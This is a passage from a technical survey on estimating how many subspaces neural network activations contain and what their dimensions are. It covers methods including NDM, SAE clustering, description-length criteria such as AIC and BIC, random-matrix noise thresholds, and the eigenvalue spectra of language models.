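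It does this by rotating the space until neighbouring points within each subspace are as close together as possible. Suppose half of 100 activations have a value between 0 and 1 on the $x$-axis and zero on the $y$-axis, and the other half have the reverse. Each also has an independent value between 0 and 1 on the $z$-axis. The correct division is the $xy$-plane and the $z$-axis. In that plane, the points lie on two lines, and the average nearest-neighbour distance, summed over the two subspaces, is about 0.015. If the division is the $xz$-plane and the $y$-axis, half the points scatter across a square, and the total rises to about 0.045.

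Formally, NDM learns a rotation or reflection $R$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left\|\hat h_n^{(s)} - \hat h_{n^*}^{(s)}\right\|,$$

where $\hat h_n^{(s)}$ is the part of the transformed activation $Rh_n$ in subspace $s$, and $n^*$ is its nearest neighbour there. Short neighbour distances indicate low entropy, and a rotation can't change the entropy of the whole space. Lowering the entropy of the separate parts therefore makes them less dependent on each other.

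NDM learns the number and sizes of the subspaces by merging them during training, because the rotation alone doesn't determine either. It starts with many small subspaces of equal size and regularly estimates the mutual information between each pair, which measures how much information one subspace contains about the other. It divides this estimate by the pair's total dimension and merges pairs for which the result exceeds a threshold. Training stops when no pair exceeds the threshold.

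Huang and Hahn tested this on a small network that stored two sets of 20 features in 12 dimensions, using five dimensions for each set. NDM found the right number of subspaces and separated the two sets almost perfectly, but it returned sizes of 6 and 6. The sizes have to add up to 12, so NDM added one of the two unused dimensions to each subspace. In larger examples, the division was close but imperfect because the rotation sometimes got stuck before reaching the best solution.

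The GPT-2 experiments used tasks where earlier research had identified what information the model uses and at which layer. In one task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Replacing the contents of one 64-dimensional subspace with values from a prompt about 1701 lowered the probability of a valid year by 30 percentage points, while doing the same to any other single subspace lowered it by no more than about 5.

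They measured how concentrated the effects were with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace has the entire effect. They also computed it after dividing each effect by the subspace's dimension or variance, so that large subspaces would have no automatic advantage. Over five tests, NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative, which clustered SAE directions, and 0.21 for a random rotation. However, on the test for the name of a sentence's subject, NDM scored lower than the SAE clusters without this division, at 0.50 compared with 0.74.

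These tests support the subspaces more than they support the count. The table shows how the merging threshold affected the number of subspaces in the four layers tested, with the other settings at their best values:

| Merging threshold | Number of subspaces in each layer | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9, 9, 9, 9 | 0.66 |
| 0.03 | 9, 9, 9, 10 | 0.65 |
| 0.04 | 11, 11, 12, 13 | 0.71 |
| 0.05 | 12, 15, 14, 15 | 0.71 |

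The number of subspaces ranged from 5 to 19 across all the settings Huang and Hahn tried. They chose 0.04 because it did best on these tests, but 0.05 scored almost as well and produced more subspaces.

NDM's results also depend on the starting size. It began with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions in GPT-2's 768-dimensional activations, so it could not return more than 24 subspaces, and every size had to be a multiple of 32. Six of the 13 subspaces in the last layer tested were still at their starting size and may need far fewer than 32 dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi's 4,096 groups for the same model are also a preset number, and these groups can overlap, whereas NDM's subspaces must be perpendicular. Neither method's count directly measures how many features GPT-2 has.

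### Clustering directions that an SAE has already learned

Grouping the directions of an existing SAE takes less compute, but the groups may inherit the SAE's mistakes. In published SAEs, Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters with about twice as many directions as dimensions, which suggests that several directions often share one subspace. On Jerpelea and Ananthram's synthetic data, the better of two methods for grouping directions after training recovered 65 percent of a feature's variance on average, compared with 77 percent for the block-sparse dictionary. When features tended to occur together, grouping fell to 59 percent while the dictionary stayed at 77 percent.

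In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) used clustering to look for features in Gemma 2 9B that represent probabilities geometrically. If any of three hidden states could have produced a text, a model could represent their probabilities as a point in a triangle, with one corner for each state. Four states would need a tetrahedron. Earlier researchers had found such shapes in small models trained on artificial sequences.

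Levinson started with the 16,384 directions of a published SAE and applied **k-subspace clustering**, which sorts directions into a fixed number of clusters and fits a subspace to each. One run used 512 clusters, with an average of 32 directions each, and another used 768, with an average of about 21. The method estimated a rank for each cluster, and Levinson kept only those with a rank of at least three. A neural network then fitted shapes with different numbers of corners to the activations from each remaining cluster. Thirteen clusters passed this screening, eight from the first run and five from the second. Eleven fitted a triangle and two fitted a tetrahedron.

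A cluster can look like a triangle just because its SAE directions cover different parts of a space. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the whole shape predicted the next word better than the best single direction did. Five of the 13 clusters passed this test for points near the corners or in the interior, and none of three clusters formed from random directions did. Steering the model towards a corner was less informative, because the random clusters scored about as well as most of the real ones. Only one cluster, apparently related to grammatical person, both passed the prediction test and steered better than all the random clusters.

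On an artificial model with five known features, the same procedure found all five and the right number of corners for each. That result supports using the method to estimate the size of a candidate feature, but the 13 clusters in Gemma are not an estimate of how many such features it contains. Different numbers of clusters would group the directions differently, and Huang and Hahn's tests provide little basis for choosing between them. When they clustered GPT-2's SAE directions, the best scores from 10 clusters and from 100 clusters were both 0.56.

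## Choosing the number and sizes that give the shortest description

Adding subspaces or dimensions never makes the best achievable fit worse, so model selection penalizes each addition and accepts it only if the fit improves by more than the penalty. Shortest-description methods measure both the fit and the penalty in bits so that they can be added.

### The price of one more subspace

Two standard criteria start from the log-likelihood $\log\hat L$ of the data under the best-fitting version of a model. They also use the number of free parameters $p$ and the number of data points $N$. The **Akaike information criterion (AIC)** and the **Bayesian information criterion (BIC)** are

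$$\text{AIC} = -2\log\hat L + 2p, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\log\hat L + p\ln N,$$

and the model with the lowest value wins.

The penalties differ because the criteria have different aims, as Wax and Kailath explained in *Determining the Number of Signals by Information Theoretic Criteria* (1983). Akaike wanted to estimate how far a fitted distribution is from the true one. The fitted distribution looks closer than it is when judged on the data used to fit it, and the penalty $2p$ corrects for this bias. Schwarz, who introduced BIC, gave each candidate model a prior probability and chose the most probable model given the data. Rissanen chose the model with the shortest **description length**, the number of bits needed to transmit the model and the data encoded with it.

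In large samples, Schwarz's and Rissanen's approaches lead to the same criterion, so description length is half of BIC, converted from natural-log units (nats) to bits. Each parameter takes $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 N$ bits. This is roughly the precision worth transmitting, because $N$ points typically determine a parameter only to within about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of its scale. With a million points, that is about 10 bits per parameter.

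A $d$-dimensional subspace of $D$-dimensional space has $d(D-d)$ free parameters. Its basis contains $dD$ numbers, but $d^2$ of them only determine which of many equivalent bases is used. For $d = 3$ and $D = 4{,}096$, that leaves 12,279 parameters. With a million activations, BIC requires one more such subspace to raise the log-likelihood by at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 12{,}279 \times \ln 10^6 \approx 84{,}800 \text{ nats}.$$

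A feature that rarely appears has few chances to earn this back. Suppose its variance is ten times the noise variance in each of its three directions, and that a model without the subspace treats this variation as noise. Adding the subspace then gains $\frac{3}{2}(10 - \ln 11) \approx 11.4$ nats for each activation in which the feature is present. The table shows how often the feature must appear to cover the cost:

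| Criterion | Activations | Price in nats | Appearances needed | Share of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1 million | 12,279 | 1,080 | 0.11% |
| BIC | 1 million | 84,800 | 7,400 | 0.74% |
| BIC | 10 million | 99,000 | 8,700 | 0.09% |

The real thresholds are higher, because the model must also record which activations contain the feature, but their exact values matter less than how they change with the amount of data. Ten times as much data raises BIC's penalty by only a sixth, so features about eight times rarer become worth including. If a language model has many rare features, the estimated number of subspaces will keep growing with the sample size even though the network stays the same.

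### The dimension of a single subspace

Wax and Kailath wanted to find how many signals reach an array of sensors. With $q$ independent signals and equal noise at every sensor, the true covariance matrix has $q$ large eigenvalues, and all the others equal the noise variance. In a sample covariance matrix, the small eigenvalues are never exactly equal. The usual method tested whether they were close enough to equal, but someone had to choose the threshold for each test.

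Their criterion needs no threshold. For each candidate dimension $k$, it sets aside the $k$ largest eigenvalues and compares the arithmetic mean $a_k$ of the rest with their geometric mean $g_k$. The two means are equal only if all the remaining eigenvalues are equal. Wax and Kailath worked with complex-valued signals. For real-valued data such as activations, the description length in nats becomes

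$$\frac{N}{2}(D-k)\ln\frac{a_k}{g_k} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{k(2D-k+1)}{2}\ln N.$$

The first term is the cost of treating the remaining directions as equal noise, and the second is the price of the parameters.

For example, suppose 200 points in five dimensions have sample eigenvalues 6, 3, 1.3, 1.0 and 0.9. The table gives half of each criterion:

| Dimension $k$ | Misfit | AIC price | AIC total | BIC price | BIC total |
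|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141.3 | 0 | 141.3 | 0 | 141.3 |
| 1 | 49.7 | 5 | 54.7 | 13.2 | 63.0 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 9 | 12.7 | 23.8 | **27.5** |
| 3 | 0.3 | 12 | **12.3** | 31.8 | 32.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 14 | 14.0 | 37.1 | 37.1 |

AIC counts the direction with variance 1.3 and BIC does not. With the same eigenvalues from 2,000 points, BIC would count it too, because the misfit grows in proportion to $N$ while BIC's penalty grows only with $\log N$. AIC would then choose four dimensions.

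Wax and Kailath use this difference in growth to show that minimizing description length finds the true dimension as the sample grows to infinity. Leaving out a real dimension eventually worsens the fit by more than the penalty for including it. A superfluous dimension improves the fit only by chance, and the improvement does not grow with the sample, so BIC's growing penalty eventually rules it out. AIC's penalty stays fixed, so it keeps some probability of choosing too many dimensions. In the simplest case, with one superfluous parameter, AIC accepts it about 16 percent of the time at any large sample size, while BIC accepts it about 0.02 percent of the time with a million points.

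According to *On information theoretic criteria for determining the number of signals*, with limited data AIC tends to overestimate the number of signals even when they are strong, while description length tends to underestimate it when they are weak or moderate. The proof also assumes that $D$ stays fixed as $N$ grows. This assumption is a poor fit for a feature that appears 5,000 times in a 4,096-dimensional space, where noise alone spreads the sample eigenvalues widely.

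### Several subspaces of different sizes

Huang, Ma and Vidal (2004), in *Minimum Effective Dimension for Mixtures of Subspaces*, argued that a mixture of unequal subspaces needs a more general notion of dimension. Earlier criteria typically assumed a known distribution for the errors as well. The effective dimension is the count from the earlier example of two crossing lines, divided by the number of data points:

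$$\text{ED} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_i d_i(D-d_i) + \sum_i N_i d_i\right],$$

where $N_i$ is the number of points in subspace $i$. The method chooses the union of subspaces with the smallest effective dimension among those that fit the data within a given error tolerance. It makes no assumption about the noise distribution, but the user has to set the tolerance. Huang and colleagues combined the criterion with GPCA to estimate both the number of subspaces and their dimensions from noisy data.

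Another version, used in *An Integer Programming Approach To Subspace Clustering With Missing Data*, adds $\lambda$ times the effective dimension to the squared error. The method builds a large pool of candidate subspaces and selects the combination with the lowest total. A larger $\lambda$ favours smaller subspaces, so the user has to choose $\lambda$ instead of a tolerance. *Fusion Subspace Clustering for Incomplete Data* similarly proposes generating groupings at many penalty strengths and then comparing them with AIC.

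Unequal dimensions remained difficult long after 2004. *Subspace Clustering for Panel Data with Interactive Effects* (2019) reports that a penalized criterion worked reasonably well on simulated subspaces of equal dimension, but calls finding the dimension of each subspace an open problem.

For neural activations, the bigger difficulty is that effective dimension places each point in one subspace. Take the earlier example of 100 feature planes with two active at a time, now in 4,096 dimensions. The table counts the millions of numbers needed to describe the activations without error:

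| Description | Subspaces | 100,000 activations | 1 million activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 200-dimensional subspace | 0.8 | 20.8 | 200.8 |
| Union of 4,950 four-dimensional subspaces | 81.0 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| Sum of 100 planes | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

The sum of planes gives by far the shortest description, but a search over unions can't find it, because a criterion can only choose among the kinds of model it compares. Of the other two descriptions, the single subspace is shorter up to about 409,000 activations, and the 4,950 subspaces are shorter beyond that.

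### How the allowed error determines the groups

Ma and colleagues count bits directly. They ask how many it takes to store each point with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$. One way to picture this is to fill the region occupied by the data with small spheres whose size depends on $\varepsilon$. Storing a point then only requires the label of the sphere that contains it. If the covariance of a group has eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$, the label takes about

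$$R = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{D\lambda_i}{\varepsilon^2}\right) \text{ bits}.$$

Directions with much less variance than $\varepsilon^2/D$ add almost nothing to the description length, so a plane with small enough noise takes about as many bits to describe as a clean one. A group of $m$ points takes $(m+D)R$ bits, of which $DR$ describe the region itself. Recording which group each point belongs to takes another $m\log_2(N/m)$ bits.

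Consider two perpendicular lines in a plane, with 100 points on each and a variance of 1 along each line:

| Allowed error $\varepsilon$ | Bits as one group | Bits as two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,345 | 980 |
| 0.5 | 469 | 523 |
| 1 | 202 | 362 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, separating the lines saves more than the 200 bits needed to label the points. For the same data with $\varepsilon$ above about 0.39, it no longer does, and the shortest description has a single group.

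Checking every grouping would take too long, so Ma and colleagues start with each point in its own group. They repeatedly merge the two groups whose union saves the most bits, and stop when no merge saves any. This gives the number of groups without a separate counting step. They tested the method on five arrangements of three to five subspaces with unequal dimensions, in spaces of three to eight dimensions. It found the right number of subspaces and the right dimensions in all 25 trials of each arrangement when $\varepsilon$ was set to the true noise level.

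The true noise level is usually unknown, so the range of $\varepsilon$ that gives the right answer is more informative. For two lines and a plane, the largest value that worked was about 300 times the smallest. For subspaces of dimensions 7, 5, 2, 1 and 1, it was only about six times the smallest. Ma and colleagues call these ranges phases, by analogy with ice and water. As they increased $\varepsilon$ for 358 noisy points from two lines and a plane, the algorithm first left every point in its own group. It then put them all into one three-dimensional group, separated them into the correct three groups, and finally merged them again because the origin alone described every point accurately enough.

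The first of these phases is a failure of the search. At very small $\varepsilon$, each halving of the error adds about 1,080 bits to the description of a single group and about 1,430 bits to the description of 358 separate groups, so the single group must eventually give the shorter description. But merging any two isolated points makes the description longer, so the algorithm stops without merging any.

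Sparse data cause the same kind of failure. With 1,200 points from three subspaces, each with half as many dimensions as the whole space, the algorithm succeeded when the whole space had up to 56 dimensions. In larger spaces, it returned groupings with longer descriptions than the true one. The algorithm was more robust to outliers. When Ma and colleagues added 300 random points to the 358 from two lines and a plane, it put the outliers in a fourth group and still found the lines and the plane. With 400 or more outliers, it merged the plane with the outliers.

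The running time grows as $N^3 + N^2D^3$, which is about $7 \times 10^{22}$ operations for a million activations of length 4,096. Ma and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with photographs, so they sampled 1,000 patches and reduced them to eight dimensions before clustering. A sample of 1,000 activations would contain few examples of most features in a language model.

### Testing the fit on data left out

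Testing each model on points it was not fitted to also avoids rewarding complexity. *Subspace clustering of high-dimensional data* (McWilliams and Montana, 2012) applies this idea to clusters that each have their own PCA subspace. Ordinary reconstruction error always falls as a subspace gains dimensions, so points may move to the largest subspace whether or not they belong there. The paper's method leaves out one point at a time and measures how much each point influences the fit of its cluster. A point with a large influence probably belongs elsewhere. The leave-one-out error also helps choose the number of clusters and the dimensions of their subspaces.

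Leaving points out does not by itself produce a preferred dimension, however. If $v_1, \dots, v_d$ are perpendicular unit vectors fitted without the point $x$, its reconstruction error is

$$\|x\|^2 - \sum_{r=1}^{d}(v_r^\top x)^2.$$

Each additional direction subtracts another square from a new point's squared reconstruction error, even if the direction was fitted to noise, because we still choose the best coordinate for that point along each direction.

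McWilliams and Montana use an approximation that avoids repeating PCA for every point and penalizes some overfitting. For one direction, it divides a point's ordinary error by $1-h$, where $h$ is the point's share of the total squared coordinates along that direction. If all points have equal shares, this raises the error by about 5 percent in a cluster of 20 points and by a negligible amount in a cluster of a million. A test that hides some coordinates of a new point and predicts them from the others would be stricter, because directions fitted to noise can make those predictions worse.

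Fel and colleagues had the same problem with their block-sparse dictionaries. Larger blocks reconstructed even held-out activations better, so they compared block sizes by description length.

### The shortest codes for a vision model

Description length had already proved useful for SAEs. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde and Pearce (2024) argued that training for reconstruction and sparsity alone favours extremely large dictionaries, because a dictionary with an entry for every input needs only one active entry at a time. On images of handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used features for significant line segments rather than whole memorized digits or tiny fragments.

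Fel and colleagues extended this approach to groups of directions in DINOv3, a vision model that learns from images without labels. Its activations have 768 dimensions, and each describes one patch of an image. If a dictionary has $G$ blocks of $b$ directions and uses $k$ blocks at a time, the description of an activation has four costs:

| Cost | What it pays for | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|
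| Support | Which blocks are active | $\log_2\binom{G}{k}$ |
| Code | Coordinates within the active blocks | $\sum_g p_g\sum_j \frac{1}{2}\log_2(\sigma_{gj}^2/\delta)$ |
| Residual | What the blocks leave unexplained | $\sum_a \frac{1}{2}\log_2(\lambda_a/\delta)$ |
| Dictionary | The blocks' directions, shared among $N$ activations | $\frac{1}{2N}\,Gb(D-b)\log_2 N$ |

Here $p_g$ is how often block $g$ is active, $\sigma_{gj}^2$ are the variances of its coordinates when it is active, and $\lambda_a$ are the variances of the residual. The allowed distortion is $\delta$, and directions with less variance than $\delta$ cost nothing. (The actual calculation uses a smoother formula that avoids a sudden change at $\delta$.)

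To choose $\delta$, the researchers rounded the activations more and more coarsely and tested how well simple classifiers could use them. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until the rounded activations captured less than about 80 percent of the variance. For depth estimation, they had to capture about 90 percent of the variance to keep 95 percent of the accuracy. The main analysis therefore allows a distortion of 20 percent, and the researchers repeated it at 10, 5 and 1 percent.

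Grouping directions into blocks can save bits when specifying which are active. Identifying 8 active blocks out of 8,192 takes $\log_2\binom{8192}{8} \approx 89$ bits. If each block has four directions, an SAE with the same number of directions and active coordinates needs about 362 bits to identify 32 active directions out of 32,768. Larger blocks also leave a smaller residual, but they need more coordinates and a larger dictionary.

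Fel and colleagues trained 96 dictionaries for each of three designs, with blocks of 1 to 32 directions. For the Grassmannian design, whose directions within a block are perpendicular, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. This held for every number of blocks and active blocks tested, and the best size shrank as the number of blocks grew. The Vanilla design did best with one to three directions per block, so single directions were sometimes as good as any grouping. The researchers caution that description length changes little near its minimum, and they trust the overall trend more than any particular size.

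Each curve in the comparison keeps the number of blocks and the number of active blocks fixed, so encoding the support takes the same number of bits at every block size. The 273-bit saving in encoding the support therefore doesn't explain these minima. A dictionary with blocks of four has four times as many directions and active coordinates as the SAE on the same curve. The minimum shows the block size beyond which extra directions no longer shorten the total description. This is a weaker result than showing that grouping a fixed set of directions saves bits. The researchers also limited the total number of directions, so they could test the largest dictionaries only with blocks of one to four.

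The result also depends on the amount of data. A dictionary of 8,192 four-dimensional blocks has about 25 million parameters. Encoding them adds about 250 bits per activation to the description if a million activations share the dictionary, but only 3 bits if 100 million do. Fel and colleagues report the best block size for each number of blocks, but they do not use description length to estimate how many blocks DINOv3 needs.

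A different code could also lead to a different choice of size. Their code treats the coordinates within a block as Gaussian, so it doesn't give a shorter description when they have a more specific shape. For a circle of radius 1 with $\delta = 0.01$, the smooth version of the formula gives 5.7 bits for the two coordinates. If the only points on the circle are the seven weekdays, naming the day takes 2.8 bits. The shorter description is then a list of seven points, and the plane is no longer needed to locate them.

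The length of a description can depend on how a fitted model's weights are recorded, even when the subspaces are the same. The region-based model in *From Directions to Regions* gives every region some weight for each activation, and Fel and colleagues calculated long descriptions for it. Keeping only the largest weight made the descriptions much shorter and hardly changed the reconstruction.

### How many dimensions a block uses

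The best block size is a single value for the whole dictionary, so Fel and colleagues also measured how many dimensions individual blocks use. The mean stable rank levelled off near three, even when each block could use 16 dimensions. They conclude that DINOv3's features are on average about three-dimensional.

The effective rank, a second measure, gives a very different number for the same blocks. It is the exponential of the entropy of the variances, after scaling them to add up to one. Like the stable rank, it equals 16 if all 16 directions have the same variance. In the Vanilla and Grassmannian dictionaries, it was 60 to 66 percent of the available dimensions, or about ten out of 16. In the Group Lasso dictionaries, which shrink the coordinates, it was about 17 percent, or less than three.

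Both numbers can be correct. If a block has one direction with variance 1 and fifteen with variance 0.133, its stable rank is 3 and its effective rank is 11.5. The stable rank is low because it divides the total variance by the variance of the strongest direction. Keeping only three directions because the stable rank is 3 would discard more than half of this block's variance.

The average also hides differences between blocks. If half the blocks in a dictionary use one dimension and half use five, the mean is three, the same as if every block used three. A block's dimension may also differ from a feature's, because a block may contain several features or only part of one.

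Fel and colleagues suggest that three dimensions may reflect the spatial tasks that DINOv3's activations support. They do not expect the result to carry over directly to language models, and suspect that block sparsity is a poor match for language, where features may be hierarchical or depend on the order of the text.

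## How noise hides weak dimensions

Most of these methods have to decide at some point whether a weak direction belongs to a subspace or is just noise. With unlimited data, the covariance matrix would settle the matter, as in Wax and Kailath's sensor problem. If the points lie in a $d$-dimensional subspace and carry **white noise**, which is independent between directions and has the same variance $\sigma^2$ in all of them, then $d$ eigenvalues exceed $\sigma^2$ and the rest equal it. The dimension is the number of eigenvalues before the drop. (The eigengap of an affinity graph is a different gap, which counts subspaces.)

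A finite sample makes the drop in the eigenvalues less sharp, because PCA picks out the directions with the most variance in the sample, and among thousands of directions some have high variance by chance. With 100 points in 4,096 dimensions, at most 100 eigenvalues can be nonzero. The total noise variance of $4{,}096\sigma^2$ is spread over those 100 directions, so each gets about $41\sigma^2$ instead of $\sigma^2$.

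### The noise edge

Let $\gamma = D/N$, where $N$ is the number of points. When $D$ and $N$ are both large, the largest eigenvalue that white noise produces is close to

$$\sigma^2(1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2.$$

This is the **noise edge**. A direction with signal variance $\theta$, on top of the noise, produces a separate eigenvalue only if

$$\theta > \sigma^2\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

Below this threshold, the largest eigenvalue ends up at the noise edge, as it would with no signal. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved this for complex Gaussian data with at least as many points as dimensions, and conjectured the same threshold for real data. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, cover real data that need not be Gaussian and samples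 with fewer points than dimensions, such as a small cluster of activations.

For 10,000 activations of length 4,096, $\sqrt\gamma$ is 0.64 and the noise edge is $2.69\sigma^2$. A direction needs a signal variance above $0.64\sigma^2$ to show up above that edge. For a cluster of 100 activations, $\sqrt\gamma$ is 6.4, the edge is about $55\sigma^2$, and the signal variance has to exceed $6.4\sigma^2$.

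Directions that do pass the threshold appear at

$$(\sigma^2+\theta)\left(1+\frac{\gamma\sigma^2}{\theta}\right),$$

which is always more than their true variance. In the cluster of 100, a direction with ten times the noise variance should give an eigenvalue of $56.1\sigma^2$. The edge is at $54.8\sigma^2$, and the random variation of the eigenvalue is about as large as the difference, so even this direction would be easy to miss.

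The formulas describe a limit, but they are accurate at moderate sizes. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 Gaussian points in 2,000 dimensions, with noise variance 1 and two directions of total variance 3 and 4. The theory predicts eigenvalues of 6 and 6.67 for these directions, and the simulation gave 5.85 and 6.40. When the variables took only the values $-1$ and $1$, the simulated eigenvalues were 6.01 and 6.73.

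Counting the eigenvalues above the noise edge is safer than using the gap rule, which looks for the largest ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues. If two directions have signal variances of $30\sigma^2$ and $5\sigma^2$, the true eigenvalues are 31, 6 and then 1 repeatedly, in units of $\sigma^2$, and the largest ratio comes after the second. With 10,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, the sample eigenvalues are about 31.4 and 6.5, followed by noise starting at 2.69. The largest ratio now comes after the first, so the gap rule reports one dimension, even though two eigenvalues are above the noise edge.

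Solving the threshold for $N$ gives the number of points that a direction needs:

$$N > D\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\theta}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a direction whose variance equals the noise variance takes about 4,100 activations when $D = 4{,}096$, and detecting one with a tenth of that variance takes about 410,000. Dalili and Mahdavi also give a sample size sufficient to estimate a feature's subspace. It grows only with the logarithm of $D$, but their result assumes no noise.

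### More subspaces, fewer dimensions each

Dividing the data among more subspaces leaves fewer points for each. With $K$ groups of equal size, the threshold becomes

$$\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{KD}{N}},$$

so four times as many groups double the signal variance that a direction needs.

Suppose 10,000 activations fill a single three-dimensional subspace, with signal variances of $20\sigma^2$, $5\sigma^2$ and $\sigma^2$. When they are analysed together, all three dimensions are detectable. If a clustering method splits them at random into ten groups, the detection threshold rises to $2.0\sigma^2$ and only two dimensions are detectable in each group. With 100 groups, only one is. Over-segmentation therefore gives the wrong dimensions as well as the wrong number of subspaces. The result, 100 separate lines, would look like confirmation to a researcher who expects one-dimensional features.

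Keeping all the activations in one group can also hide a feature. Suppose a feature has a signal variance of $10\sigma^2$ but is present in only 1 percent of the 10,000 activations. Its variance averaged over all of them is $0.1\sigma^2$, well below the threshold of $0.64\sigma^2$. In a group containing only the 100 activations where it is present, its variance is $10\sigma^2$, above the threshold of $6.4\sigma^2$. Correct sorting lowers the strength a feature needs to be detected by a factor of $\sqrt K$, but the sorting has to rely on other information because the feature can't be detected beforehand.

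### Two cut-offs with different aims

Using the noise edge requires knowing $\sigma^2$. **Parallel analysis**, which Horn introduced in 1965, avoids this by generating noise from the data. The popular version takes a table with one row per data point and one column per coordinate, and shuffles each column separately. This keeps each coordinate's variance but removes the correlations between coordinates. The method then compares the largest singular value of the real table with the largest from each of, say, 19 shuffled tables. If the real one is larger than all of them, it counts as one dimension. The method repeats the comparison for the second singular value, and so on, stopping at the first one that fails.

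Parallel analysis keeps the components that are larger than unrelated coordinates would produce, without minimizing any error. In *Deterministic parallel analysis*, Dobriban and Owen (2017) attribute its good reputation to its selecting the components above the largest noise singular value. The noise variance can differ between coordinates, but the noise in each coordinate must be independent of the noise in the others.

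The main weakness of shuffling is what Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Shuffling turns a very strong component into extra noise, which raises the noise edge that other components must exceed to be detected. They simulated 500 points in 300 dimensions, using a faster version that calculates the noise edge from the column variances instead of shuffling. A component that was easy to find next to one of equal strength was missed once the other had about 44 times its variance. Subtracting each component after finding it and recalculating the edge mostly solved this in simulations.

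Subtracting each accepted component before testing the next failed on real data. For 1,043 people and 9,730 genetic markers, ordinary parallel analysis found 212 components and the calculated version found 122. With subtraction, each component removed lowered the threshold for the next, and the method accepted all 1,042. A stricter version, which keeps a component only if it can be estimated accurately, found 4. Dobriban and Owen saw clear structure in plots of at least the first eight components and much less after that. None of the four counts matches this very well, though nobody knows the right number.

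The stricter version borrows its standard from earlier work, including Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*. They wanted to know which components of a noisy matrix to keep so that the result is as close as possible to the clean matrix, in squared error. If the matrix is square, with $N = D$, the answer is to keep singular values above

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt3}\sqrt{N}\,\sigma \approx 2.31\sqrt N\,\sigma,$$

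while the noise edge corresponds to $2\sqrt N\,\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is unknown, the cut-off is 2.858 times the median singular value. Other shapes have other constants.

The **Gavish–Donoho threshold** is higher than the noise edge because a component can be real and still do harm. Noise tilts the estimated direction away from the true one. With 10,000 points in 4,096 dimensions and a signal as strong as the noise, the principal angle between them is about 50 degrees. Keeping such a component adds more error than it removes. The table converts both cut-offs into the signal variance that a direction needs when $D = 4{,}096$:

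| Points | Noise edge | Signal needed for a separate eigenvalue | Signal needed to improve the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1.13σ² | 0.06σ² | 1.0σ² |
| 10,000 | 2.69σ² | 0.64σ² | 2.0σ² |
| 1,000 | 9.1σ² | 2.0σ² | 6.9σ² |
| 100 | 55σ² | 6.4σ² | 45σ² |

With a million points, a direction whose signal variance is half the noise variance stands out clearly. The Gavish–Donoho threshold discards it however much data there is, because keeping it would add more noise than signal. Gavish and Donoho show that, in the limit of large matrices, their threshold never does worse than keeping as many components as the true rank. That makes it a good way to clean data, but the number of components it keeps is not meant to estimate the dimension.

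### What the spectra of language models look like

The measured spectra of language model activations keep falling. If the weak directions were white noise, the spectrum would level off. With a million activations of length 4,096, all the noise eigenvalues would lie between $0.88\sigma^2$ and $1.13\sigma^2$.

*Spectral Lens* (Liu, Paquette and Sous, 2026) fitted a power law, $\lambda_j \propto j^{-\alpha}$, to the ranked eigenvalues of activation covariances in models with up to 3.57 billion parameters. Early in training, $\alpha$ was roughly between 0.6 and 1. At 0.8, the eigenvalue falls by 43 percent each time the rank doubles, but the 400th and 401st differ by only 0.2 percent. The paper distinguished a learned head of the spectrum from an unresolved tail, but it took the ranks for the tail fit from a preset list based on model size: 100 to 200 for 12 layers, 200 to 400 for 36, and 400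 to 800 for 48. It also found that models trained with different batch sizes had different spectra at the same loss, so a fixed cut-off could give different dimensions for two models that predict text equally well.

A single power law doesn't fully describe the singular values. In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) measured how well one fits at each layer of 25 text models. A poor fit was a better sign of a useful layer than the exponent was, so the deviations seem to carry information. However, singular values can deviate from a power law without having a gap in their spectrum.

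The slow decay might not come from learned features. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, describe power-law spectra as ubiquitous in vision and language tasks. They prove that when Gaussian inputs with such a spectrum pass through a layer with random weights and a polynomial activation function, the output's spectrum has the same exponent, up to a logarithmic correction. Word frequencies are one possible origin, since *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power law for token embeddings from token frequencies.

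A few directions also tend to dominate the variance. In *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) found that 30 principal components held 40 to 90 percent of the variance in six language models, whose activations have about 5,000 dimensions. Their prompts were short lists of word pairs in a fixed format, so ordinary text would probably need more components to reach the same share. Parallel analysis suffers from shadowing under these conditions.

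Variance was also a poor guide to which of the 30 components mattered. Lee and Vijayan picked three components that related the question word to the answer word and three that did not, then changed the activation by the same amount along each set. In three of the four models tested, changes along the related components altered the answer in 96 to 100 percent of trials, compared with 1 to 25 percent for the other set.

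Suppose a spectrum like this has eigenvalues $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13, \dots$ down to $\tfrac{1}{4096}$. The first 30 hold 45 percent of the variance. Keeping half the variance takes 48 directions and keeping 90 percent takes about 1,680, so the estimated dimension depends almost entirely on the percentage chosen. The noise edge is no more informative. If we set $\sigma^2$ to the median eigenvalue and have a million activations, about 1,800 eigenvalues are above the edge. But this rule can never return more than 2,048, because half the eigenvalues are always below the median. On a smooth spectrum it returns a little less than that, whatever features the model has.

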